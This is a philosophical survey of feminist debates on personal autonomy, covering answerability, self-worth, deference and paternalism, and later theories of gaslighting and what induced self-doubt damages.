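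Christman also doubted that answerability needs other people. If its purpose is to make sure we have thought through our commitments, he wrote, a machine programmed to ask the right questions would serve as well. If its purpose is to have people treat one another as answerable, then Westlund relies on an ideal of social life that reasonable people reject. Her notion of owing a response explains what the machine would leave out, because one can answer its questions without thinking one owes it anything. But it does not explain why someone who rigorously questions his own values, while feeling that he owes nobody an account of them, is any less autonomous.

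### Whether answerability is a neutral requirement

Westlund calls her condition formal, meaning content-neutral, because it concerns a person's stance toward her commitments and not what they are. Benson disagreed because a person who holds herself answerable already applies to herself the norm that one ought to respond to criticism in certain conditions, and people disagree about that norm. Westlund's theory also needs some view of which challenges are legitimate. Benson thought, too, that a person must regard herself as competent and worthy to answer before she can hold herself answerable.

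A father may have been brought up to believe that fathers explain themselves to nobody. Westlund replied that such a person can be autonomous as long as he is ready to answer for that belief. He does not have to approve of answerability. She compared her condition with reflective endorsement, which some theorists require for autonomy without requiring people to endorse their theory.

Benson's argument is stronger here. The comparison with endorsement is inexact, because a person can endorse a desire without thinking that she ought to endorse her desires, whereas an answerable person must feel that she owes a response. The father does not meet Westlund's condition if he gives his reasons only to keep the peace. He must treat himself as owing them, whatever he says about fathers in general. The condition is therefore weakly substantive, because it requires autonomous people to accept a norm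 in practice.

But Westlund is right that the norm leaves people free to live as they like, including in deference to a husband. She also came close to conceding Benson's point, since she doubted that formal and weak substantive theories differ sharply. For her, the important distinction is between both of these and theories that prescribe a particular view of the good life. Benson agreed that a theory of autonomy should not prescribe such a view, and insisted that his own did not require anyone to hold a liberal or egalitarian view of her worth.

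Benson's claim that self-regard must come before answerability is less convincing. He argued that people can think themselves competent to answer without being disposed to do so. This shows that the two attitudes differ, but not that answerability depends on self-regard. When a guest asks the doctor's wife why she left the table, she may feel strongly that she owes him an explanation and struggle to give one, though she expects it to be worthless. She then holds herself answerable without regarding herself as competent to answer.

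Westlund granted that severe self-doubt can undermine autonomy, but she thought almost any theory would imply this, because self-doubt can disable abilities that every theory relies on. She would not make answerability depend on a particular belief about oneself. Some people who put themselves last, perhaps including Hill's Deferential Wife, take pride in doing it well, so they have plenty of self-worth in one sense but lack it in another. Westlund instead treated holding oneself answerable as itself a distinctive kind of self-respect. This avoids Benson's problem, but the doctor's wife can have this kind of self-respect while expecting nothing she says to count, so Westlund has to explain in some other way what is wrong in her case.

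### Confident defenders of oppressive norms

A person who has absorbed oppressive norms may have no trouble answering for herself. Rocha described women who believe in the Taliban's rules for women and can defend them against anyone. He also used the example of Clayton Bigsby, a character from a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who has written scores of books defending his views and does not know that he is black. Rocha supposed that Bigsby would keep these views after learning the truth. He found it strange to call such people autonomous when their own values imply that they are worth less than others.

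Benson's condition gives no reason to deny that overconfident people are autonomous, because they regard themselves as fully competent to answer for themselves. Westlund's reply is better, because she thinks answerability involves humility, or openness to the possibility that one's commitments are indefensible. Bigsby has an answer to everything but cannot imagine being mistaken, so he is gripped by his values however fluently he defends them. On Westlund's view, too much confidence can undermine autonomy just as too little can.

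This reply doesn't help with a woman who listens carefully, admits which objections she cannot meet, and still believes that wives should obey. Westlund accepts that she is autonomous, while Rocha would presumably deny it. He did not claim to have proved that a theory of autonomy must exclude her, and it seems he could exclude her only because of what she values. But he weakened one reason for including her. Westlund worried that calling oppressed people non-autonomous would expose them to disrespect. Rocha suggested that we owe respect to anyone capable of autonomy, even if she has not achieved it. On that view, we should reason with such a woman rather than coerce her, since a new way of life could be autonomous only if she chose it autonomously.

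An observer can also find it hard to tell openness from politeness. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, uses Westlund's account to address cases in which a person's own sense of her autonomy conflicts with other people's judgment of it.

Stoljar raised the opposite difficulty, about people whom nobody challenges. A girl who lives where girls may not go to school might never hear anyone question her future as an obedient wife. If she is autonomous because she would respond to criticism if she heard it, her critical reflection remains purely hypothetical. And she may never develop the disposition to respond, because people acquire it through education and open argument.

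Westlund replied that most of us hold some values that no one has ever questioned, and that this does not make us less autonomous. She saw an important difference between being open to challenge but never meeting one and not being open at all. This is a good answer for people who already have this openness, but it does not explain how the girl would acquire it. Westlund thought that most cultures are varied enough to offer some basis for criticism. In a culture that is not, her condition may be harder to meet than the tests of actual reflection that she considered too strict.

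### Authority and recognition

On Benson's account, an agent authorises herself, but Mackenzie doubts that anyone can do this without other people. Her 2008 article, later published in Spanish as *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo* (Mackenzie 2019), compares two patients who refuse treatment.

Ms B had run a hospital social work department until a malformation of the blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She asked her doctors to turn it off. Three psychiatrists judged her competent to decide, but two changed their minds, the ventilator stayed on, and the doctors prescribed antidepressants. In 2002 the High Court ruled in her favour. Mackenzie bases the other patient, Mrs H, on a real clinical case. Mrs H has lost a leg to bone cancer, and her husband, ashamed of her disability, has left her. Her doctors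 think she has a fairly good chance of surviving for some time, but she feels worthless without him and wants no further treatment if the cancer spreads.

In Mackenzie's view, Ms B has authority over her decision, while Mrs H's authority is in doubt. To have this authority, a person must see herself as a legitimate source of decisions about her own life. That depends on self-respect (a sense that her views deserve as much attention as anyone's), trust in her own convictions and feelings, and a sense that her life is worthwhile. Mackenzie argues that people need recognition from others to develop and keep these attitudes. Mrs H's marriage gave her little sense of being an equal or of having a life worth living for its own sake.

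Mackenzie concludes that Mrs H's doctors would not respect her autonomy by simply doing what she asks now, but that they must not coerce her either. They should try to understand how she sees her situation and then help her see it differently, so that she might come to value herself as a friend, a grandmother or a gifted seamstress. Christman had objected that theories like this are perfectionist, since they treat some values as valid for a person whether or not she accepts them. Mackenzie accepts that her theory is perfectionist in one respect, because it requires a just society to provide the recognition that people need to govern themselves.

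The case of Ms B suggests a narrower role for recognition than Mackenzie gives it. The hospital refused to recognise Ms B's authority for months, yet she went on believing that she had it. Other people may have had a causal role in forming that belief earlier in her life. The hospital deprived her of the power to have her decision carried out, and the court restored it. Westlund makes a stronger case for recognition in her later *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, where she argues that our powers to change what others may do to us depend partly on others recognising our equal authority to use those powers. If a man always hears a woman's "no" as coyness, she cannot successfully refuse him, however sure she is of her right to refuse.

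Mackenzie's theory is also risky when doctors apply it. Ms B thought that life on a ventilator would be intolerable for her, and a doctor might take that as a sign of low self-esteem. Mackenzie takes it as a sign that Ms B wanted her life to be meaningful. Her interpretation is convincing because Ms B explained herself so well to three psychiatrists and a judge. A patient with the same attitudes but less skill in argument could easily look like Mrs H.

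### Autonomy as a status that others grant

If recognition can build a person's sense of her own authority, perhaps others should offer it before she has that sense. Ben-Ishai's conference paper *The Sexual Politics of Ascriptive Autonomy* (2009) defines autonomy as both a capacity to determine one's own ends and a status that other people confer. The idea comes from Mika LaVaque-Manty's reading of Kant, on which children learn to govern themselves partly because adults let them make some real choices. Ben-Ishai extends it to adults who lack self-worth. Treating them as autonomous credits them with more autonomy than they have, but it may help them acquire it. Friends of the doctor's wife could keep inviting her, ask what she thinks of a book, and argue with her as they would with anyone else.

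Ben-Ishai warns that this generosity may hide whatever damaged the person. Her example is a magazine article about research on female desire, whose subtitle called the researchers "postfeminist". Treating women as full sexual agents may encourage them to become such agents, but it may also suggest that sexism is over, or that women are to blame for violence they suffer after expressing desire. She still thinks the practice does more good than harm if people pay attention to the circumstances.

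Her proposal is plausible as an account of how people become autonomous, and Benson could accept it, since it describes a way to restore the self-regard he requires. It is less plausible that the status is part of autonomy itself. If it were, Ms B would have become less autonomous on the day a psychiatrist revised his report, though nothing about her had changed. It is better to say that she lost a status she was entitled to, and that she was entitled to it because she could still govern herself.

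### Whom to answer to

Being open to criticism also makes a person vulnerable to her critics. In *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, Hinchman and Westlund (2023) discuss a case from the philosopher Mirja Pérez de Calleja about young people whom ISIS recruited online. The recruits seemed to be answerable in Westlund's sense. They took challenges to their beliefs seriously, discussed them at length and changed their minds. Meanwhile the recruiters used conspiracy theories to turn them against their families and friends, until the recruits trusted nobody else.

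Hinchman and Westlund conclude that autonomy requires reasonable trust in others, and that the recruiters had damaged the recruits' capacity for it. Reasonable trust requires being ready to stop trusting someone if evidence appears that she does not deserve it, but it does not require evidence in advance that she does. If we let our own judgment pick out the people worth listening to, they could hardly correct that judgment. Hinchman and Westlund imagine a ruler who allows a secretary to remind him of his plans but never to question them. He relies on the secretary's memory but is as closed to criticism as before.

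They also place a duty on the person being trusted, because a skilled manipulator may leave no evidence to find. A trustworthy adviser cares whether it is reasonable for the other person to trust her. If a financial adviser earns a commission on the pension she recommends, she should mention it and explain why her advice is still sound, even if the pension is the best available.

This makes Westlund's theory more plausible, because her original condition did not distinguish between critics who deserve an answer and critics who exploit one. It also brings the theory closer to Mackenzie's, since whether a person governs herself now depends partly on the character of the people around her. But people of good character can still make honest mistakes. The doctor could have told his wife everything he knew against his diagnosis and explained why he still believed it. She would have had good reason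 to trust him and would still have come to think that she was unfit to answer for herself.

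## Whether the middle position is stable: the dispute since 2000

Benson, Govier, McLeod and Westlund all allow that an autonomous person can want anything, but they disagree about what she needs for her choices to be her own.

| Account | What a person needs | Must her view of herself be accurate? | Causal or constitutive? | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson on competence (1987–1991) | The ability to know, appreciate and apply the standards for her conduct | She needs no particular view of herself, but the ability must be real | Constitutive | A small child who can repeat a rule but cannot see the point of it |
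| Benson on self-worth (1994) | A sense that she is competent to answer for her conduct | No | Constitutive | The doctor's wife, who believes her husband's diagnosis |
| Govier (1993) | Enough trust in her competence and motives to rely on her own reflection | No, though she must be able to maintain it against criticism | Causal on the usual reading, because self-trust makes reflection effective | A rape victim who can no longer rely on her judgment |
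| McLeod (2002) | Optimism about her competence and moral integrity | It must be justified, which accuracy alone does not ensure | Constitutive | Anna, who comes to doubt her grief, and a patient who overrates her own resolve |
| Westlund (2003, 2009) | A disposition to hold herself answerable to criticism | She needs no particular belief about herself, but the disposition must be real | Constitutive | A wife who refers every challenge to her husband |

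Benson's 1994 condition did not require a person's confidence in herself to be accurate. According to Wilson, he added in 2005 that it must be reasonable, and that it is not reasonable if learning how she acquired it would typically undermine it. For example, a man who thinks he is fit to run a company only because his staff are too frightened to contradict him ought to become less confident when he discovers this. Wilson's counterexample is someone who has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in a society that has never identified it. He misses appointments, holds himself answerable for this and thinks badly of his character. Reviewing how he came to think so would not change his mind, since nobody around him knows about the disorder. He therefore passes Benson's test, although Wilson doubts that he misses appointments autonomously. Benson had used the example of the doctor's wife to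 make much the same objection to Christman.

Requiring a person's view of her own abilities to be accurate would not turn any of these accounts into a strong theory, because her view can be accurate whatever her desires are. Since 2000, the dispute has mostly been about the self-respect, self-trust or answerability that the accounts require. Some critics think these conditions exclude too few people, and others think they exclude too many.

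### A category between two others

Mackenzie and Stoljar wrote the introduction to *Relational Autonomy* (2000), the collection in which Benson returned to gaslighting. They wanted to persuade feminists who distrusted the ideal of autonomy that they needed it to understand oppression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they sorted theories of autonomy into content-neutral, strong substantive and weak substantive kinds, with the weak substantive kind as the middle position.

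Benson's 2005 essay on feminist intuitions defines a strong theory as one that places "direct normative constraints" on the preferences or values a person can autonomously form or act on. Benson thought that a weak theory could satisfy both of the feminist camps he described. It explains how an oppressive upbringing can damage autonomy, since norms of femininity may convince a woman that she is not fit to speak for herself. It also distinguishes governing oneself from governing oneself well. A woman who gives up a career to nurse a demanding father-in-law may be making a mistake, but on a weak theory she can still be choosing autonomously.

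Benson was less hopeful of agreement in his chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). He recalled that many had expected shared convictions about women's subordination to settle what autonomy is, but the disagreement had become more entrenched. He proposed asking what feminists need the concept to do. Oshana uses it to explain what is wrong with depriving women of power. She therefore denies that Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian jurist and Nobel laureate, is autonomous, because the Iranian state took away many of her political rights and her livelihood as a judge. Benson answered that we can condemn what Iran did without denying that Ebadi is autonomous, and that on Oshana's theory very few people anywhere would be autonomous. He wanted a theory to respect what people say about their own lives while still requiring that they have some authority over their choices.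 He thought that theories based on answerability do this best, whether they are weakly substantive like his own or content-neutral.

### Self-worth and oppressive norms

In the same 2000 collection, Stoljar argued against the middle position and for a strong substantive account. She began from what she called "the feminist intuition", that a preference cannot be autonomous if it comes from oppressive and misguided norms that a woman has internalised. Her test cases were the women in Luker's study of contraceptive risk, whose choices she thought rational but not autonomous.

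One such woman might believe that decent women do not plan for sex. Buying contraceptives would mean admitting to herself that she was planning it, whereas she can forgive herself for getting carried away. She thinks it over, decides that the risk this month is small, and does without. She could calmly explain all this to a friend, and she regards herself as a good judge of what decency requires. She therefore has the sense of worthiness that Benson required in 1994, although the norm has shaped her whole decision. Stoljar concluded that a condition on self-worth cannot explain why such women lack autonomy, and that a theory must also consider the norms themselves.

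Martin describes a more recent case that poses the same challenge to Benson. A university student took part in violent, degrading pornography and told interviewers that it made her feel strong, independent and in control. She wasn't seeking subordination, and she clearly thought she was competent to answer for what she did.

In 2010, Sonya Charles went further than Stoljar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her as an example of a strong theorist for whom no preference to be subservient or enslaved can be autonomous. Stoljar's objection concerns the norms behind a preference, so it might not apply to a woman who came to want to be subservient without absorbing any oppressive norm. On the view attributed to Charles, that woman's preference would still not be autonomous.

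Defenders of strong accounts have difficulty saying which norms do the damage. Wilson points out that falsity cannot be the whole answer. A sailor before Copernicus planned his voyages using a false picture of the heavens, and nobody thinks this made him less autonomous. Harmful norms need not be false either. A mother who teaches her daughter that people prefer agreeable women may be telling her the truth about their society, and the girl may still learn to suppress what she wants. Oppression is not the whole answer either, since men who give up the idea of a career in dance because it is "feminine" seem to suffer similar damage without being an oppressed group. Wilson's explanation is that these norms mislead people about what their worth depends on. If so, the damage to the woman who does without contraception is a loss of self-respect after all, though in a much richer sense than feeling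 competent to answer for oneself.

Benson, who admitted in Veltman and Piper that he had once held a view much like Stoljar's, objected to her intuition. He argued that women can have strong reasons to accept traditional norms and can still make their decisions their own. If nobody who accepts such norms can be autonomous, it is harder to describe the women who first accept them and then criticise them from within. He also argued that feminists who take women's experience seriously should respect a woman's sense that she is fit to answer for herself, even when her upbringing has given her harmful beliefs about what to do.

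Sperry supported him on a point of method. *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013) distinguishes six ways a choice can be related to a desire that oppression has deformed, and these affect autonomy differently. A theorist who judges from the norm alone cannot tell them apart. Sperry concluded that we have to look at how each woman decided, which favours content-neutral or weak substantive theories.

Stoljar's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who adopted the self-worth condition to show that all these women lack autonomy. It does not refute Benson's 2014 position, because by then he no longer wanted that result, but it shows that the weak position cannot provide everything that first drew feminists away from Frankfurt and Christman.

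### Respect and paternalism

Content-neutral theorists object that substantive conditions disqualify too many people. Friedman argues that if neutral and substantive theories are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the neutral kind, because a demanding ideal will lead people to regard more of those around them as failures and to respect fewer of them. She adds that Western cultures have long associated autonomy with a select few, typically successful white men. Christman wants a person's autonomy to give her a voice in justifying laws and to protect her from paternalism. If a woman accepts a subservient position out of sincere religious devotion, and reasons as well as anyone, he thinks denying her autonomy comes close to silencing her.

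Both had mainly the strong theories in mind, but their objection applies to weak theories as well. The doctor's wife is an awkward example for weak theories because her husband already manages her life for her own good, thinking she cannot manage it herself. Benson thinks the husband is wrong about her illness but agrees that she is not governing herself. If only autonomous people have a claim against paternalism, Benson's theory seems to permit the husband to continue.

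In *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, Daventry (2020) defends substantive theories against this objection, using an argument that is also a chapter of Wilson's dissertation. Daventry argues that critics cannot say a theory disrespects people by wrongly denying their autonomy, because this assumes that the theory is wrong. They need to identify people whom it would be disrespectful to call non-autonomous whatever autonomy turns out to be. Daventry considers the case most favourable to the critics, someone who is oppressed, believes that she runs her own life and reflects on it skilfully, and asks what the disrespect would consist in.

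One answer is that we would license interference. Daventry replies that the authority to govern oneself is different from success in doing so. On this view, which Suzy Killmister defends, the capacity for autonomy is enough to protect a person from paternalism. The doctor's wife clearly has that capacity, so her husband should stop managing her even though she is not exercising it.

Another answer, in the spirit of Narayan's warning about "dupes", is that we would overlook what she can do. But every theory in the debate, including Friedman's, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and we can praise a woman's skill in dealing with a bad set of options while thinking that something is missing.

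Meyers worries about fairness, because if oppression has made a woman less autonomous, it seems that she must do extra work to become more so. Daventry cites the philosopher Carol Hay, who thinks that oppression does burden women with unfair obligations and that this is one more reason to end it. Daventry adds that those who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as great a duty to repair the damage. People do not usually reject a moral theory for being rude to those it condemns. For example, a writer who argues that eating meat is wrong does not owe meat-eaters credit for treating animals well, even if they sincerely believe they do.

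This is a good reply to the claim that denying someone's autonomy is in itself disrespectful, but a weaker reply to Friedman, who was predicting how people will behave. A nurse who learns that patients with little self-worth lack autonomy may listen to them less, even if the theory gives her no reason to. Whether nurses would do this is an empirical question, and neither side offers the evidence needed to answer it. Daventry's argument also counts against Benson, who criticised Stoljar by appealing to respect for women's own sense of authority. If that appeal fails for Friedman, Benson cannot rely on it either, though he can still say that Stoljar confuses self-rule with ruling oneself well.

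### What the concept is for

Wilson thinks the whole debate has stalled because each side appeals to its favourite cases. Everyone can agree that the Deferential Wife guides herself in some ways and not in others. To decide whether what she lacks should be called "autonomy", we need to know what purpose the concept is supposed to serve. Wilson considers five possible purposes and concludes that existing theories, neutral or substantive, serve none of them well.

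Autonomy might matter because it makes people's lives go better, but people often cope by giving up. Wilson cites Martha Nussbaum's report of Indian women who were starving during a famine but described little hunger because they did not think they were entitled to more food. They might have suffered more if they had valued themselves more.

If the concept of autonomy is meant to tell us who is responsible for their actions, substantive accounts face a problem. Wilson imagines that the Deferential Wife votes for a politician she knows to be corrupt because her husband is voting for him. We would surely blame her, yet a substantive theorist has to say that her choice was not autonomous. Other philosophers use the concept to identify who should be free from paternalism, but the standard for that is low, and the Deferential Wife easily meets it. Nor can the concept's purpose be to respect women's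 voices, as Benson proposes, since we can't tell who is autonomous until we know what autonomy means. A concept designed to explain what is wrong with oppression would have to count oppressive norms as a threat to autonomy by definition, and Wilson thinks this gives wrong verdicts in both directions. A feminist who knows all about beauty norms may still choose high heels freely, while a man who comes under a cult leader's control can lose his autonomy without belonging to any oppressed group.

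Wilson allows that we may need more than one concept of autonomy, and this seems the most natural conclusion. When we decide whether to let the doctor's wife refuse a treatment, it should be enough that she can understand it and reason about it. But to understand what her marriage has done to her, we need a concept that takes her loss of confidence into account. Christman and Benson could then both be right, because they would be answering different questions.

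Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, is suspicious of this solution. Splitting autonomy in two looks to her like a way to avoid unwelcome results, and she thinks those who do it should explain what they gain by calling both halves "autonomy". She thinks feminists want the concept both to describe a character worth having and to limit paternalism. She argues against theories, like Oshana's, that make decent social conditions part of the definition of autonomy.

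Khader's main example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, watches her weight, and takes care never to seem aggressive, because colleagues and clients treat her better when she does. If autonomy consists in having and using the opportunities that promote well-being in one's society, an autonomous Lydia would go along with these expectations and so help keep them in place. If autonomy instead consists in living as an equal, she should behave as though the expectations did not exist, and her career would suffer. Khader thinks feminists should not recommend either course in the name of autonomy.

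Weak theories mostly avoid this dilemma. Lydia can straighten her hair while thinking the expectation absurd and herself the equal of anyone in the firm, or the same self-respect can lead her to stop. Her opinion of herself does not commit her to either choice. Khader herself exempts Westlund's theory from the argument, since a person can be disposed to answer for herself whatever her society is like.

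Khader's objection about paternalism comes closer to the weak position. If decent social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people are less autonomous than others by definition, and the usual argument against coercing them disappears. *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader's essay for *The Philosopher*, extends the complaint to theories that require self-esteem or a sense of being other people's equal. She grants that the logical connection is looser here, because oppressed people are more likely to learn that they count for less, but many never believe it. Similarly, oppressed people may be less autonomous on content-neutral theories because nobody encouraged them to reflect. Khader does not treat this as an objection to those theories, since the link is a fact about upbringing and not part of the theory. A weak theorist can make the same defence.

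The essay's practical example is harder to dismiss. Melinda Gates has written that a girl who changes her view of herself can change the culture that holds her down, but that most girls need support to do it. Khader fears that outsiders who think this way will ignore what girls say. Some girls in poor countries leave school because of violence there, or because marriage offers more security than any job they could get with a diploma. A programme to improve their self-image would not address these reasons, and might make things worse if it displaced practical help. Benson's and McLeod's accounts do not imply that girls who leave school lack self-respect, but people who believe that self-respect is the key to autonomy may look for a fault in a girl's opinion of herself before they consider the conditions at her school.

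### The reason and the preference

Even if weak theories survive these objections, they may be less neutral about what people want than their defenders think. Walsh, a content-neutral theorist, holds that strong and weak theories alike deny that the deferential housewife is autonomous, however she came to her choice. If that were so, requiring self-respect would indirectly forbid deference.

Three hypothetical women let their husbands decide about money, where to live and which school the children attend. Ruth has promised obedience as a religious discipline and thinks she and her husband are equals before God. Joan hates making decisions and is glad to be rid of them. Carol believes a wife's wishes matter less than a husband's. Wilson's condition requires a person to see her plans and desires as mattering as much as anyone's. Under this condition, Ruth and Joan can be autonomous in deferring,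 but Carol's deference is less than autonomous. All three want the same arrangement, so Carol's problem is her reason for wanting it, and Walsh's claim is too sweeping.

The condition also counts against some people whose preferences no feminist would question. Dana works seventy hours a week and would never defer to a man, because she thinks she is worthless unless she earns more than her brothers. A theorist who rules out only subservient preferences would not object to hers. On Wilson's account, Dana's ambition is as suspect as Carol's deference, since each rests on the woman's mistake about her own worth.

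Motives are usually mixed, and Carol may also love her husband and dislike quarrels. We can ask whether she would go on deferring if she came to believe that her wishes counted equally. If she would, her deference does not depend on her low opinion of herself. Daventry proposes a similar test, on which a choice is not autonomous if its best explanation includes a lack of self-respect.

But in some preferences the reason is part of what the person wants. Carol may want her husband not only to decide but also to treat her as someone who matters less, because that seems to her the proper order of things. If she stopped believing that she mattered less, she might still like him to choose the school, but that would be a different wish. The same is true of a man who wants others to humiliate him because he thinks he deserves no better. It is not true of people who enjoy pretending to be someone's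 inferior, since they know they are pretending. Wilson's condition excludes Carol's larger wish however she came by it, so here it has the same result as a direct ban on that wish.

How many preferences a weak theory excludes in this way depends on how it defines self-respect. Benson's 1994 condition excludes very few, such as a wish never to be consulted because one's opinions are worthless. Unlike Wilson's condition, it allows a Carol who confidently defends the proper order of things to want that order autonomously, just as it allowed the articulate Deferential Wife.

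Benson's definition of a strong theory mentions values as well as preferences, which raises a further problem. The belief that wives matter less than husbands is a value judgment, and Wilson's condition reduces a woman's autonomy whenever she applies that judgment to herself and acts on it. By Benson's definition, this looks like a direct constraint. It is narrow, since it concerns only her own worth and leaves almost every way of life open to her, whereas Charles's theory closes off a way of life. But it is still a constraint on content. Wilson can therefore explain why a confident, articulate Carol seems to lack autonomy, but only by giving up some of the neutrality that made the middle position attractive. Benson keeps that neutrality but has to accept that Carol is autonomous. It is hard to see how a theory could stay neutral and still deny that Carol is autonomous, because what troubles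 us about her is what she values.

In practice it is also difficult to tell Ruth from Carol. Hill's description of the Deferential Wife, which Daventry quotes at length, includes details that later discussions often leave out. She readily agrees that women are mentally and physically equal to men, if not superior, but she thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of doing it well. She also counts her own interests as less important than her husband's. These details fit both a woman who has taken on a role and a woman who thinks she matters less. Someone who confidently chooses the second description has probably been swayed by how much she defers, and so is deciding the question by the content of her preference after all.

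A friend could find out more by asking the wife what she hopes for her daughter. If she would be content for her daughter's wishes to come second in a marriage, she may well believe wives matter less. If the idea dismays her, she probably has some other reason for her own deference, or she thinks that only she matters less.

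## Theories of gaslighting since 2014 and what induced self-doubt damages

Philosophers who argue about the Deferential Wife usually take her low opinion of herself as given and ask whether it reduces her autonomy. Since 2014, a separate group of writers has studied how people induce such opinions in one another. They started from *Gaslight*, the film Benson had used twenty years earlier, but most of them aimed to explain a form of abuse, not to defend a theory of autonomy. Their cases are much more varied than Benson's, so they can be used to check whether he was right about what the victims lose.

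### Feeling mad and feeling bad

Kate Abramson began the discussion with her 2014 article "Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting". In a passage that Daventry quotes, she defines gaslighting roughly as emotional manipulation by someone who tries, consciously or not, to make another person feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are "not just mistaken, but utterly without grounds". Typically, the manipulator makes her feel crazy.

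In one of Abramson's examples, a senior colleague slaps a junior academic on the buttocks at the department's front desk. She reports it to another senior colleague, who says that the man is old, she should have some sympathy and it isn't a big deal. A third colleague tells her not to be so sensitive.

According to Manne's *Moral Gaslighting* (2023), Abramson thinks gaslighters behave this way because they cannot tolerate even the possibility of being challenged, and the only sure way to remove that possibility is to destroy the victim's independent point of view. If they succeed, the victim has "nowhere left to stand from which to disagree".

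Manne replies that many gaslighters want less than this. A man who enjoys winning arguments with his wife needs a wife who can still argue, so he would rather make her hesitant than destroy her mind. He can do this without calling her crazy. Manne's main example is Debra Newell, from the podcast *Dirty John*. Newell found arrest warrants and prison records proving that her husband was a con man, and moved out. When she visited him in hospital, he persuaded her that it was all a misunderstanding. He treated her as a bad person when she doubted him and as a wonderfully forgiving one when she believed him. She already felt guilty because she had promised to stay with him for better or worse.

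Manne calls this moral gaslighting. She suspects it works better than attacks on a person's sanity, because few people seriously doubt that they are in touch with reality, but conscientious people often worry that they are too suspicious or too slow to forgive. As support, she cites the sociologist Paige Sweet's interviews with 43 victims of domestic violence. Thirteen of the women Manne lists had abusers who condemned them morally, for example as bad mothers or unfaithful wives. Sweet recruited her interviewees through a shelter and was looking for ways abusers turn women's sexuality against them, so the interviews cannot show how common moral gaslighting is elsewhere.

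Manne defines gaslighting as the process of making someone feel fundamentally defective, for instance morally or rationally, for having mental states she is entitled to, including feelings and desires as well as beliefs. *Gaslighting-Up* (2025) starts from nearly the same definition. The definition excludes ordinary disagreement. It also excludes talking someone out of a conspiracy theory, since nobody is entitled to believe one. But it means we cannot tell whether a husband is gaslighting his wife about her jealousy until we know whether her jealousy is justified.

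### Isolation and social structures

Manne also thinks gaslighting can be structural, with no individual gaslighter. Many women have felt too ashamed to report a sexual assault, or to admit to themselves how serious it was, although no particular person talked them out of it. Sweet had objected that the public is too powerful to be a victim of gaslighting, because it can check facts and spread other accounts. Manne answers that some individual victims also resist. She grants that it is hard to make a whole population feel crazy, but thinks it fairly easy to make a group feel guilty or ashamed.

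Abramson disagrees, and returned to the subject in her book *On Gaslighting* (2024). Kirkus Reviews reports that she thinks gaslighting is best understood as something that happens between people, not as a feature of social structures. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, she argues that the gaslighter wants his target to experience herself as unable to reason, perceive or react properly, and also wants to make this true.

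Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, likewise rejects purely structural explanations, but she draws attention to people other than the gaslighter and his victim. Gregory wins over the housemaid, Nancy, and Paula takes Nancy's hostility as further proof that something is wrong with her. He also keeps Paula at home, away from anyone who might judge her differently. Bagnoli thinks this isolation is part of what gaslighting is, and that indifferent bystanders share responsibility for it. Bystanders can also end the isolation. An old neighbour notices Paula walking out of her door every day, stopping in distress and going back inside. A policeman overhears the neighbour call it scandalous, and his investigation leads to Paula's release. Adkins (2019), in *Gaslighting by Crowd*, also argues from the film that gaslighting relies on reinforcement by others, particularly in public settings such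 as workplaces. The junior academic, for example, was confident enough to report the slap until two colleagues made light of it.

Bagnoli distinguishes losing self-trust from losing self-respect, which she understands as the awareness of being entitled to make claims on other people as their equal. A scientist who finds an error in her data may reasonably doubt her result and withdraw it, but she keeps her self-respect and still expects a hearing next time. Paula, by contrast, comes to accept that Gregory should decide for her. Bagnoli compares this with a threat. Someone who hands over his wallet at knifepoint knows that the robber has no right to it, whereas Paula gives in for reasons she takes to be good.

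The doctor's wife is isolated in a different way. Nobody needs to keep her indoors, because the doctors she might meet would agree with her husband. A woman without such a husband might read a medical manual, recognise herself in the chapter on hysteria and begin to avoid company. Abramson and Bagnoli could refuse to call this gaslighting, but she would have lost the same confidence as the doctor's wife, so a theory of autonomy has to treat the two women alike.

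### Whether gaslighting needs intent

On Manne's account, people can gaslight someone while being honestly mistaken themselves. Her example is an actor called Rob, who remembered breaking his arm as a child. His mother said that she was a nurse and would remember, his father produced photographs from later that summer in which Rob wore no cast, and his brother complained that Rob was stealing his role as the one who had broken an arm. Rob came to feel like an unreliable attention-seeker, until hospital records showed that he was right and his family had forgotten.

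Other writers define gaslighting partly by its aim. In *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2019), Spear says that a gaslighter seeks control over another person by undermining her view of herself as an independent source of judgment. Abramson allows that the aim may be unconscious, and at the start of her book she calls Gregory a caricature, since real gaslighters often do not set out to drive anyone mad. Bagnoli says that her argument does not require an intentional act, but she still takes domination to be the aim of gaslighting. Benson's doctor wants his wife to be well and seems to have no such aim, even unconsciously.

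Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, argues that gaslighting requires no intention except to tell the victim something. The telling counts as gaslighting because of the dilemma it creates for her. If she believes the speaker, she has good reason to doubt her own competence. If she doesn't, she has to treat him as unreliable or even malicious and live with the consequences for their relationship.

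The doctor meets all four conditions of this account:

1. He deliberately tells his wife that she is unstable.
2. She knows, and he could know, that if this is true she has good reason to think her judgment incompetent in some area.
3. He is wrong both about her condition and about her competence.
4. She gives his word a great deal of weight.

An earlier version of Kirk-Giannini's account applied only to basic competences, such as the ability to see what colour a vase is. Scott Hill objected with the case of a woman who complains of discrimination and whose fellow students tell her that women cannot do advanced statistics. Kirk-Giannini accepted the example and dropped the restriction. The account now requires that the gaslighter's claim, if true, be strong evidence that the victim is incompetent. Telling a palaeontologist that her theory about the dinosaurs is implausible does not qualify,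 because competent palaeontologists often hold mistaken theories.

The account may still cover too much. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two brain scans, and a careful doctor tells a healthy man that he has early dementia. The man trusts the doctor and begins to doubt his memory. All four conditions hold, but few of us would say that the doctor gaslighted him. Kirk-Giannini could reply that gaslighting is sometimes blameless, though the word would then apply to cases very unlike the one in the film.

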